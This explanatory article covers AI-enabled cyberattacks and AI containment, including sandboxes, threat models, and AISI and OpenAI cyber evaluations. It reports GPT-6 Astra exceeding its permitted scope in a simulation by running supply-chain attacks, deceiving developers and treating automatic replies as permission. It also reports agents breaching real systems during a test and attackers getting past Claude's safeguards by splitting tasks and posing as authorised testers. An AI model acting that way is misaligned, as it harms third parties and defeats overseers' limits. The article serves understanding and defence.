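# Defending against cyberattacks by advanced AI and containing AI systems securely

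## What are AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI containment?

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, steal from, disrupt or damage a computer system without permission. It is AI-enabled when an AI system does some of the attacker's work, from drafting a deceptive email to running most of an operation. AI containment is the effort to limit what an AI system can reach and affect, whatever it tries to do.

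AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI containment both involve AI agents, which are models connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that take many steps towards a goal. An agent can use the same tools to repair a server or attack one. If it escapes the environment meant to contain it, it can attack other people's computers the way a human intruder does. Some agents did this during tests in 2026.

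### An ordinary intrusion

Most computer security terms come from attacks that did not involve AI, and one well-documented case illustrates nearly all of them. In March 2023 an intruder got into the network of Capita, a British outsourcing group that handles pension records and other services for hundreds of organisations. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated, and its *Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice* (2025) gives the sequence of events almost to the minute.

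At 07:52 on 22 March an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file. Capita could not establish how, though the most likely route was a "drive-by download", in which someone installs harmful software without realising it. This stage, called initial access, gave the intruder a foothold on one machine.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, explains that attackers can often look around a network with ordinary rights, but they usually need higher ones to carry out their plans. Privilege escalation means gaining more rights than one was given. This took the intruder at Capita about four and a half hours. At 12:21 the intruder logged in with a domain administrator account, one of the most powerful kinds on a network. Its holder can add and remove users, change passwords and decide what everybody else may do.

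The ICO describes one general way an intruder can get from a desk computer to an account like that. When somebody logs in, the machine keeps a scrambled form of their password in memory, and an intruder who controls the machine may be able to reuse it. If an administrator has logged in there, the intruder can then act as that administrator. The recommended remedy is tiering, which divides accounts and machines into layers and makes an administrator's credentials valid only within their own layer. Tiering applies the older principle of least privilege, which gives each person, program or agent only the rights its task requires. Capita had no tiering for its administrative accounts. It did not fix this despite at least three warnings, according to the regulator's shorter public statement, *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025).

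Over the following days the intruder mapped the network and moved from one machine and account to others, which is called lateral movement. Between 29 and 31 March the intruder stole, or exfiltrated, about 975 gigabytes of data, including personal records of some 6.6 million people. Early on 31 March the intruder finally installed ransomware, software that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, and reset the passwords of 59,359 accounts. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, classifies this last kind of step as "impact", which covers attempts to manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data.

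A high-priority alert went off at 08:00 on the first day, eight minutes after the download. Capita aimed to respond within one hour, but its understaffed security centre took 58 hours to isolate the machine. Had it met its target, it would have cut the machine off more than three hours before the intruder first logged in as an administrator. Detection worked but the response was too slow, a distinction that matters for any plan to contain AI agents by monitoring them.

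A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they are not permitted to do. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Advent Glossary* (2018) also includes weaknesses in a process. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and a patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could repair it. Zero-days are valuable to attackers because no patch exists. Capita knew about the weakness that let its intruder spread, so that weakness was not a zero-day.

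Defenders try to use several independent safeguards, so that the failure of any one is not enough for a breach. This approach is called defence in depth. At Capita, a malicious download led to a serious breach only because the other safeguards were missing or slow.

### Sandboxes and containment

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which code runs with restricted access to anything outside it. The idea is much older than AI agents. The glossary entry *Sandbox*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a definition from a March 2000 bulletin, in which an untrusted application runs "in a highly controlled environment" with only the permissions it needs, and usually without access to the file system or the network. Its example is the Java applet, a small program that a web page could run on a visitor's computer. The visitor had no reason to trust the program's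 author, so the browser limited the program's access to the computer.

The arrangement is similar for an AI agent. The model produces a command, the command runs inside the sandbox, and the result goes back to the model, which uses it to generate the next step. The command should be able to reach only files that nobody minds losing, in case it deletes everything it can find.

Containment covers the sandbox, the passwords and keys the agent holds, the network traffic that may leave its environment (called egress), and the people who read its output and act on it. A perfectly isolated sandbox achieves little if the agent inside has a key to the company's customer database. Engineering can't entirely remove the trade-off between containment and usefulness, because an agent that can affect nothing is useless, and each permission that makes it useful gives the defender one more thing to consider.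 This trade-off applies to every kind of isolation, though some kinds are much stronger than others.

### Three threat models

How well a safeguard works depends on what it is meant to stop. A threat model describes who might attack, what they are able to do, and what the defender wants to protect. Discussions of "AI and cybersecurity" tend to conflate three threat models.

In an AI-enabled cyberattack, a person uses an AI system to attack somebody else, and the system does what that person asks. A sandbox is little help if the attacker controls it, since he will open it. Defence depends on the target's own systems and on whatever the AI's developer does to refuse or detect such use.

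An AI system may also exceed its task, taking a route to its goal that nobody authorised, even though nobody has tampered with it and its user means no harm. For example, an agent may have to solve a puzzle inside a test network when the answer is on a machine outside it. If the agent can reach that machine, it may treat going there as just another step. Containment is the natural answer to this kind of risk, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) described in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). CAISI wrote that even uncompromised models may threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems, for instance through "specification gaming", which means satisfying the letter of an instruction in a way its author did not intend.

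An outsider can also turn an AI system against its own user. The most common form of this attack is agent hijacking, which CAISI's staff explained in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025). An agent built on a language model generally receives its developer's instructions and the material it is working on together, as one input. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in an email, file or website, and the agent may follow them as if they came from someone it should obey. Attackers can also corrupt the data a model learns from.

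CAISI tested hijacking attacks on an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, then among the more resistant models. The strongest attack already in the test suite succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and specialists from the UK AI Security Institute then devised new attacks for this model, and the best of those succeeded 81% of the time. In a separate set of five malicious tasks, allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The model is long out of date, and these percentages don't describe current models. But resistance to known attacks is still weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who studies the specific system and can keep trying.

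CAISI's notice covered the hijacking of agents and misbehaviour by uncompromised models, and it explicitly excluded the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks. That division makes sense for guidance on building agents securely, but one incident can involve more than one threat model. An attacker who hijacks an agent can use it to attack others. An agent that leaves its sandbox on its own looks much like any other intruder to the company whose server it enters.

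### The 2015 research agenda

The proposal to study these problems together goes back at least to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, Daniel Dewey was then a research fellow at Oxford, and Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT. The article grew out of a conference that year on the future of AI and formed the basis of an open letter that thousands of people signed.

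"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" sorted the ways an AI system can fail into four areas of research. Verification means checking whether the system meets its formal specification. Validity concerns whether a system that meets its specification might still behave badly, as when a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible empties its dustbin on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. Security is the prevention of "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties", and control is people's ability to correct a system once it is running. The paper said that attackers would probably use AI in the near term, and it expected AI to help detect intrusions, analyse malicious software and find exploitable flaws in programs.

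Russell and colleagues were unsure how AI would affect security in the long term. It might make security harder, because systems would grow more complex and AI-based attacks might be extremely effective. It might also make security easier, because AI techniques and more reliable low-level software could leave well-protected systems much less vulnerable than those of 2015. They leaned towards the second view, since the conflict between attackers and defenders appeared to favour defenders "from a cryptographic perspective", and they thought this might be a reason to pursue defensive research wholeheartedly.

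They gave no argument for the cryptographic point, but the standard one compares how much work each side must do. A secret key of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values, so each added bit doubles the work of an attacker who has to try them all, while adding very little for the defender. Greater intelligence on both sides does not obviously change that ratio. This gives defenders a real advantage, but only when the attacker has to break the cipher itself. The intruder at Capita avoided doing so by using malware to recover and decrypt passwords saved in the browsers of a machine the intruder already controlled. A strong cipher gives no protection once an intruder can use the key. Whether AI favours defenders overall depends mostly on factors other than ciphers.

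The passage then turns to very general and capable systems, which the authors expected to pose security problems of their own. If researchers have not solved validity and control, they wrote, it may be useful to create "containers" for AI systems that could have undesirable behaviours and consequences "in less controlled environments". (Their "container" is any enclosure for an AI system. It has nothing to do with the software containers that programmers use today.)

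The container is a controlled environment for an AI system. Everywhere else is less controlled, including the open internet, a company's internal network, and a conversation with somebody who has the authority to grant access. The concern is how the system would behave outside the container, or how its actions could affect the outside while it is still contained. The container is therefore a fallback for when nobody can yet show that the system would behave well without it.

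Their account of validity shows why the boundary matters so much, although they did not draw the connection. They noted that a proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A container can make φ true by fixing which files exist, which tools work and which machines respond. Outside the container φ may be false, and then the proof guarantees nothing about the system's behaviour. Ordinary testing has the same limit, because good behaviour in a sandbox is evidence only about behaviour under those conditions.

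*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion document from the Future of Life Institute, whose president is Tegmark, took this worry further. It raised the possibility that a system with harmful goals would behave well in the container to gain trust, if its makers intended to release it eventually. It concluded that the ability to inspect a system's beliefs and goals might be even more important than containment. It also called for research on how an AI might persuade its operators to let it out, on leaks through the physical hardware, and on "tripwires" that shut a system down when it does something suspicious. Another requirement was that AI builders should want to use the container, so it should not slow their work or stop them from running the same experiments as before. That now looks like one of the document's more practical remarks, since a safeguard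 doesn't work if engineers switch it off.

Russell and colleagues acknowledged that building a container that works for any AI system might be prohibitively difficult. They suggested designing the AI system and its container in parallel, so that the known strengths and weaknesses of each could inform the design of the other. For example, a system built only to prove theorems needs no network connection, so its container can leave out the network, while a container for any possible system could not. They added that anomaly detectors, which flag departures from normal activity, and automated exploit-checkers "could be of significant help". They did not define exploit-checkers, but the term most naturally refers to programs that search other software, including the container, for flaws before an attacker or an AI system uses them.

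Those two tools suggest why the paper puts both dangers under one heading. Its only explanation is that defending against attacks from "within" a system, as well as from external actors, should raise "interesting and profitable questions" for computer security. The Capita case gives a fuller reason. By 07:53 on the first morning, the intruder was code running on a machine inside the network. An AI agent in a sandbox starts from much the same position, except that its operator put it there on purpose. From then on, the dangerous steps are the same for both (gaining more rights, reaching more machines and sending data out), and so are many of the remedies. A patch closes a hole to both, and a detector that notices one may notice the other, provided somebody responds to the alarm.

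The overlap is only partial. A laboratory can study and retrain its own AI system before running it, which it cannot do with a criminal. It also has to give the system enough access to do real work, whereas it has no reason to give an intruder any. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar view of AI agents in general. The specialists who responded to CAISI's 2026 request widely agreed that fundamental cybersecurity practices still apply but need adapting. Defenses against hijacking probably need the most adaptation. The 2015 passage on containers covers attackers outside and inside the system, but it does not discuss an outsider who manipulates the AI inside by writing to it.

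## How can advanced AI carry out or assist cyberattacks?

The intruder at Capita had to get in, gain access rights, spread through the network, steal data and lock files, and each step took time and skill. AI systems can now do some or all of this work. In real attacks so far, they have mostly made familiar methods faster and cheaper. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in a November 2026 speech that AI let attackers find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses "at a scale and pace that was once unimaginable", but had not invented new ways of attacking. Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* covered the speech.

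Evidence about how advanced AI can carry out or assist cyberattacks comes from controlled tests and reports of real attacks, which are easy to confuse with each other. The tests measure what a model can do when testers give it network access and turn off the safeguards that normally block hacking, while the reports describe what people did with the models available to them. The most capable models get the best test results, but the attackers the FBI described in late 2026 mostly used cheaper ones.

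### What changes at each stage of an attack

An attack starts with choosing a target and looking for a way in. This used to take a lot of skilled work, so attackers had reason to concentrate on targets that looked worth the effort. An AI agent can examine hundreds of targets for little more than the price of the computing, so being small or unremarkable protects an organisation less than it once did. The FBI has seen this kind of searching with ARTEX, an open-source framework released in July 2026 that directs several AI agents against a network. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the bureau found the tool particularly effective against neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and the back ends of mobile apps.

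Advanced AI can help attackers break into systems by deceiving people. A convincing message used to require research on each victim, but language models now do both the research and the writing for almost nothing. In June 2024, Gharun Lacy, a security official at the US State Department, predicted that a phishing email "will now call you by a nickname that you had in high school", according to FedScoop's *AI fuels rise in attacks from 'unsophisticated threat actors'* (2024). Attackers have since gone beyond text. Amazon reported in November 2026 that one group had used live deepfakes (AI-generated faces or voices) to get past the identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges.

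The other way to break in is to exploit a flaw in software. Few people can write a working exploit for a well-made program, and this has protected everyone else. In April 2026, Liz Kendall, the UK's business secretary, wrote to company leaders that the most serious attacks had relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals, but that AI models were becoming able to do the same work (quoted in Computer Weekly, *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*). The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, because attackers may not need days to exploit a published flaw.

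Once inside, an attacker needs higher privileges and access to more machines. The FBI found that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The intruder at Capita took only about four and a half hours to get from the first download to an administrator's account, though the comparison is rough because the two times start at different points. A security team that responds as slowly as Capita's would fail to stop either kind of attacker. The larger change is that a small group can run more intrusions at the same time.

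AI can also help attackers after they have broken into a system. Someone who has stolen hundreds of gigabytes of data still has to find the valuable part, and a model can read and sort it. A model can also install backdoors that let the attacker return later, which security specialists call persistence. AI agents can work on a problem through the night, and the attacker loses only some computing time when an attempt fails.

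Attackers have also come to need less skill over the same period. At the 2024 event that FedScoop covered, the FBI's Cynthia Kaiser said AI was making attackers "at least mildly better" and helping beginners reach an intermediate level. In its alert of 13 November 2026, the bureau warned that people "with minimal technical expertise" could run complex attacks on several targets at once, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. ARTEX produces noisy traffic that may well set off alarms, but the FBI worries that defenders have too little time to respond to them.

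### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has repeatedly measured how well advanced models can perform the tasks involved in cyberattacks. One of its two main kinds of test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to find a weakness in a target and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In December 2025 AISI reported that models succeeded at apprentice-level exercises about half the time, up from under 10% two years earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. No model had completed an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at that level 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

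Each exercise tests a single skill, but a real intrusion chains dozens of steps together. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for measuring a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent's goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The agent has standard security-testing tools and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

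In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. AISI had initially reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. With only 10 attempts per model, one extra success raises the score by ten percentage points, so small differences between models don't mean much.

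A second range, "Cooling Tower", covered industrial systems. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's office-network section, so the test didn't show how the model would handle industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

A success rate of three in ten can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, because only one attempt has to succeed. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 97%. On a real network they would not be independent, because a failed attempt can alert the defender, who then closes the route. Neither range reproduced this, because nobody was defending the simulated networks and AISI did not penalise actions that would have triggered security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once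 it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI also estimates how quickly these abilities are growing. For each exercise in its narrow suite it has a figure for how long a human expert would take. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. From a model's successes and failures it works out a time horizon, the length of task at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models of each period, which amounts to

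*h*(*t*) = *h*<sub>0</sub> · 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>

where *h* is the time horizon, *h*<sub>0</sub> its starting value, *t* the time elapsed and *T* the doubling time. AISI put *T* at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. The revision is bigger than it looks. With a doubling time of 8 months the horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year, and with 4.7 months it grows about 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came in well above even the faster trend.

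The estimate is reasonably robust. Leaving out any single model kept the doubling time before Mythos Preview between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and data from METR, a non-profit that measures AI systems on software tasks, imply 4.2 months. But only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The doubling time is decent evidence of rapid growth up to early 2026, but the suite is too easy to measure how much later models have improved.

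### A hardened network falls

AISI had said that undefended cyber ranges would soon be too easy. It spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate account systems for the corporate, management and research parts of the network, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on the machines. The designers also did not build in a route for attackers, whereas "The Last Ones" had a known path through it.

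The models started with network access but no login credentials. Their only objective was to take control of the research systems by recovering the scrambled password of the chief administrator account. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both cost roughly $10 or $11 an hour, so the newer model was cheaper because it finished sooner. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

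The models' methods may matter more than the price. The models formed hypotheses about the services they encountered, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Horne's remark that AI has invented no new ways of attacking may therefore soon be out of date, at least for individual techniques.

A misconfigured router also made the test easier by letting the models reach internal services that should have been accessible only after they broke into outer machines. AISI described this as a position of "assumed compromise", in a passage Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The results therefore show what a model can do once it is partly inside a network, but provide little evidence about whether it could have got in. AISI plans to test the two starting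 positions separately in the next version.

Other conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards. The software patches dated from before September 2026, and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation. Above all, no security team, human or AI, was watching. A competent team would have plenty of time to step in during a 15-hour run if the agent set off an alarm and somebody responded to it, but Zero Energy did not test either condition.

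However, most real networks are messier than the simulated one, with forgotten servers and old software that give an attacker more to exploit. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought that Zero Energy might be more secure than many live company networks. In its analysis, the NCSC said it was possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some UK companies' networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. This assessment seems about right. An organisation with nobody watching its network at night has reason to worry about the result, which doesn't show how an organisation with a good security team would fare.

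### OpenAI's "Critical" level

Three months earlier, on 1 September, OpenAI itself had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (2026), a level it had never assigned before. The rating falls under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, which grades models by what they could do in fields such as cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI had released the first model that it treated as "High" in this field, the level below "Critical".

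A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them. The second is that it can, given only a high-level goal, devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets.

On ExploitBench, one of the standard tests OpenAI used as evidence, Astra scored 100%. The test consists of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. This was Astra's most impressive score on the standard tests, but it deserves the least weight because details of old vulnerabilities are public and the model may have seen them in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different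 published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second set of 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and it found and used two zero-days in the process.

The expert-led tests are more convincing. OpenAI gave Astra ordinary research tools and the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, and asked it to attack them. Human experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to contribute ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra adapted its attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It also went from ordinary user rights to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

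Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, also examined Astra before release. On its FrontierCyber suite, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Most of the improvement was on challenges Irregular rates as easy, where the success rate rose from 14% to 63%, according to its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Some successes involved serious zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

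That last finding is hard to reconcile with a definition based on hardened systems. Perhaps the two companies use the term differently, since OpenAI counts a current browser release as hardened and Irregular seems to reserve "fully hardened" for something tougher. Two targets in a laboratory would be weak evidence for the "many" systems in the first condition, though Irregular's zero-days add to it. The evidence for the second condition looks stronger since December. AISI said its Zero Energy results supported the conclusion that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold, according to News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

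A Critical rating describes a model's abilities and does not forbid its release. It requires OpenAI to guard against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself, both during and after development. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and began releasing Astra on 3 September, limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. When testers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as classifiers that check users' requests, have to catch the requests that the model does not refuse, which were about one in twelve in these tests.

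### Attacks that nobody requested

Most of these tests told the model to attack a target. On 28 September, AISI published results on whether models stay within the permitted scope of a security test. The test ran in a simulation, so no live system was at risk, and AISI switched off the classifiers that would normally block attacks. GPT-6 Astra went outside the scope and completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. A supply-chain attack corrupts software from a trusted supplier to reach the people who install it.

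Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra used false identities to deceive developers and fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Astra often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, including when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks when AISI rewrote the instructions to make the permitted scope explicit.

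A rate like 29.2% reflects both a model's ability to carry out an attack and its inclination to try. A model that can't complete a supply-chain attack will score zero even if it is willing to attempt one, so differences in ability may explain some of the gap between Astra and the older models. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often in general.

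OpenAI's own tests had ranked the models in the opposite order from AISI's simulation. OpenAI placed decoy targets next to very difficult tasks and counted how often a model tried to attack the decoys instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Both results can be correct because the situations differed, but Astra's score in OpenAI's tests was a poor guide to its behaviour in AISI's simulation. On 9 September, OpenAI had added a caution to its system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

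AISI says the main weakness of its result is that Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial and behaved differently because of them. AISI still thought the model might attempt such things outside a simulation. By then, OpenAI's agents had already broken into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July.

### Attacks in the field

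The first widely reported case of an AI system running most of an espionage campaign became public in November 2025. Anthropic had noticed unusual activity in mid-September and traced it to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes with high confidence is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government bodies, and broke into a small number of them.

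People chose the targets and approved the major decisions. Claude did most of the rest, including mapping networks, writing exploits, collecting passwords, and sorting the stolen data by value. Investigators estimated that it performed 80–90% of the work, at times sending several requests a second (Knutsson, *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine*). The attackers got past its safeguards by splitting the operation into harmless-looking pieces and telling Claude it was working for a security firm on an authorised test.

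Some security researchers disputed the account. They complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as the addresses or files involved, that would let others check it, and they questioned how much the model had added to existing hacking tools. The 80–90% figure is the company's own estimate of the model's share of the work, based on its own records, and it doesn't measure how important each step was. A model could carry out a thousand routine steps while a person made only four decisions, and the operation could still depend on those four. Claude also invented credentials and mistook public data for secrets, so somebody had to check its claims. Even if the sceptics are right, the campaign showed that attackers were willing to hand an agent most of a real operation.

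A year later, the evidence no longer depends on one company. ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to one from an outside provider, and its agents then turn the users' instructions into tasks. Its author said he meant it for authorised testing. He removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October 2026, but copies and a commercial edition still circulate. By early November, researchers had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed to the internet, although nobody knows how many belonged to criminals.

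iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists the main cases. An attacker combined ARTEX with Claude Code agents against three South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out with ARTEX, in which the gang stole about 8.2 million records. A group that Microsoft describes as aligned with China used it in an attack through ConnectWise, a supplier of backup services.

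The larger numbers in these reports are overstated or uncertain. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that the attackers in the ConnectWise attack tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 that they had actually compromised, or about 7%, but several accounts say that the attack gave access to all of them. Accounts of an espionage group called Vapor Panda differ even more. One says it attacked over 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, and another says it breached about 140 targets in 11 days. Both could be true, since "at least nine" is a minimum, but neither gives a usable success rate.

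Amazon observed ARTEX agents directly when some of them attacked decoy systems it runs to study intruders. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, the decoys recorded a campaign to steal the keys that customers use to pay for AI models. The attackers used the stolen keys to run the agents that searched for more keys, so the victims paid for the computing. Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved on other people's systems, and Claude's invented credentials show that such claims can be false.

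The field reports show that criminals and state-linked groups run agents against real organisations and sometimes succeed, but none of the reports measures how much AI helped the attackers. That would require comparing similar attackers with and without AI, and criminals don't take part in such trials. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker on Zero Energy.

Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX consoles that the FBI analysed, above all the inexpensive DeepSeek Flash family. The FBI attributed this to the models' balance of ability and low cost, and to their lack of visible safeguards when a user presents the work as a security test. GTG-1002 had to work to get Claude to accept the same claim. Nobody has publicly documented criminals using a model of Astra's ability, with its safeguards off, against a real company.

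How long that will last depends largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider to refuse requests or notice abuse. AISI found that a leading open-weight model trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial* reports that the NCSC puts the gap at 4 to 6 months and expects that open models could match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

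## Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

If open-weight models do catch up with GPT-6 Astra in 2027, anyone will be able to use that level of skill, including the people who maintain software and run networks. The effect on security will depend on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. Political scientists call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance.

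AI probably favours attackers at present, at least against organisations that are slow to install patches, but it may favour defenders in the long run. How long the attackers' advantage lasts depends more on how fast patches reach vulnerable machines than on how well AI finds flaws.

### What each side has going for it

Software makers can use AI to search their source code and remove flaws before release, when no attacker has the program yet, and these repairs last. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and then fixed them. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, points out that attackers will never be able to use those flaws again.

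The people who run a network know which machines matter and how everything connects, while an intruder has to work that out. In *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier reports that Miessler, a security writer, expects this knowledge to eventually give defenders the advantage. Defenders can also use encryption, which is easy to apply and very hard to break.

However, attackers can often get in through a single flaw on one forgotten machine, while defenders have to protect every machine. Defence in depth reduces this advantage because an intruder who gets in must still complete several more steps without being stopped.

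A repair also takes more work to finish than an exploit does. Somebody has to write the patch, check that it breaks nothing, and get it onto every affected machine. A hospital can't restart its scanners whenever a supplier publishes an update. Some devices can't accept patches at all, and nobody bothers to patch many of the others. An attacker whose exploit fails can usually try again. Schneier thinks it seems easier to find and exploit flaws than to find and fix them.

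Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can work out what the flaw was by comparing the program before and after the update. In a September 2026 post collected under *Entries Tagged "AI"* (2026), Schneier warned that AI systems are good at this, so attackers will have exploits as soon as an update appears. He also quoted a programmer whose agents could find an exploit from just a rough idea of the flaw. The programmer could have been using that exploit well before the public patch came out.

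An older argument is that openness helps defenders more than attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) attributes it to the legal scholar Peter Swire, who reasoned that software flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and that knowing about them prompts programmers to fix the code. This works if defenders can act on the knowledge about as fast as attackers can. AI cuts the time an attacker needs to study a patch, but a hospital may still have to wait for scheduled maintenance to install it.

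Defenders were at a disadvantage long before modern AI, according to Joshua Saxe's *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*. He recalls that the testers his employers hired back then to attack them reached their objectives "to an alarming degree". This is one person's experience, but he describes the disadvantage as common knowledge in the field.

### The cryptographic claim

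Russell and colleagues saw a cryptographic advantage for defenders in 2015, and it still looks real for ciphers themselves. It would disappear only if a human or an AI found a mathematical shortcut for breaking a widely used cipher.

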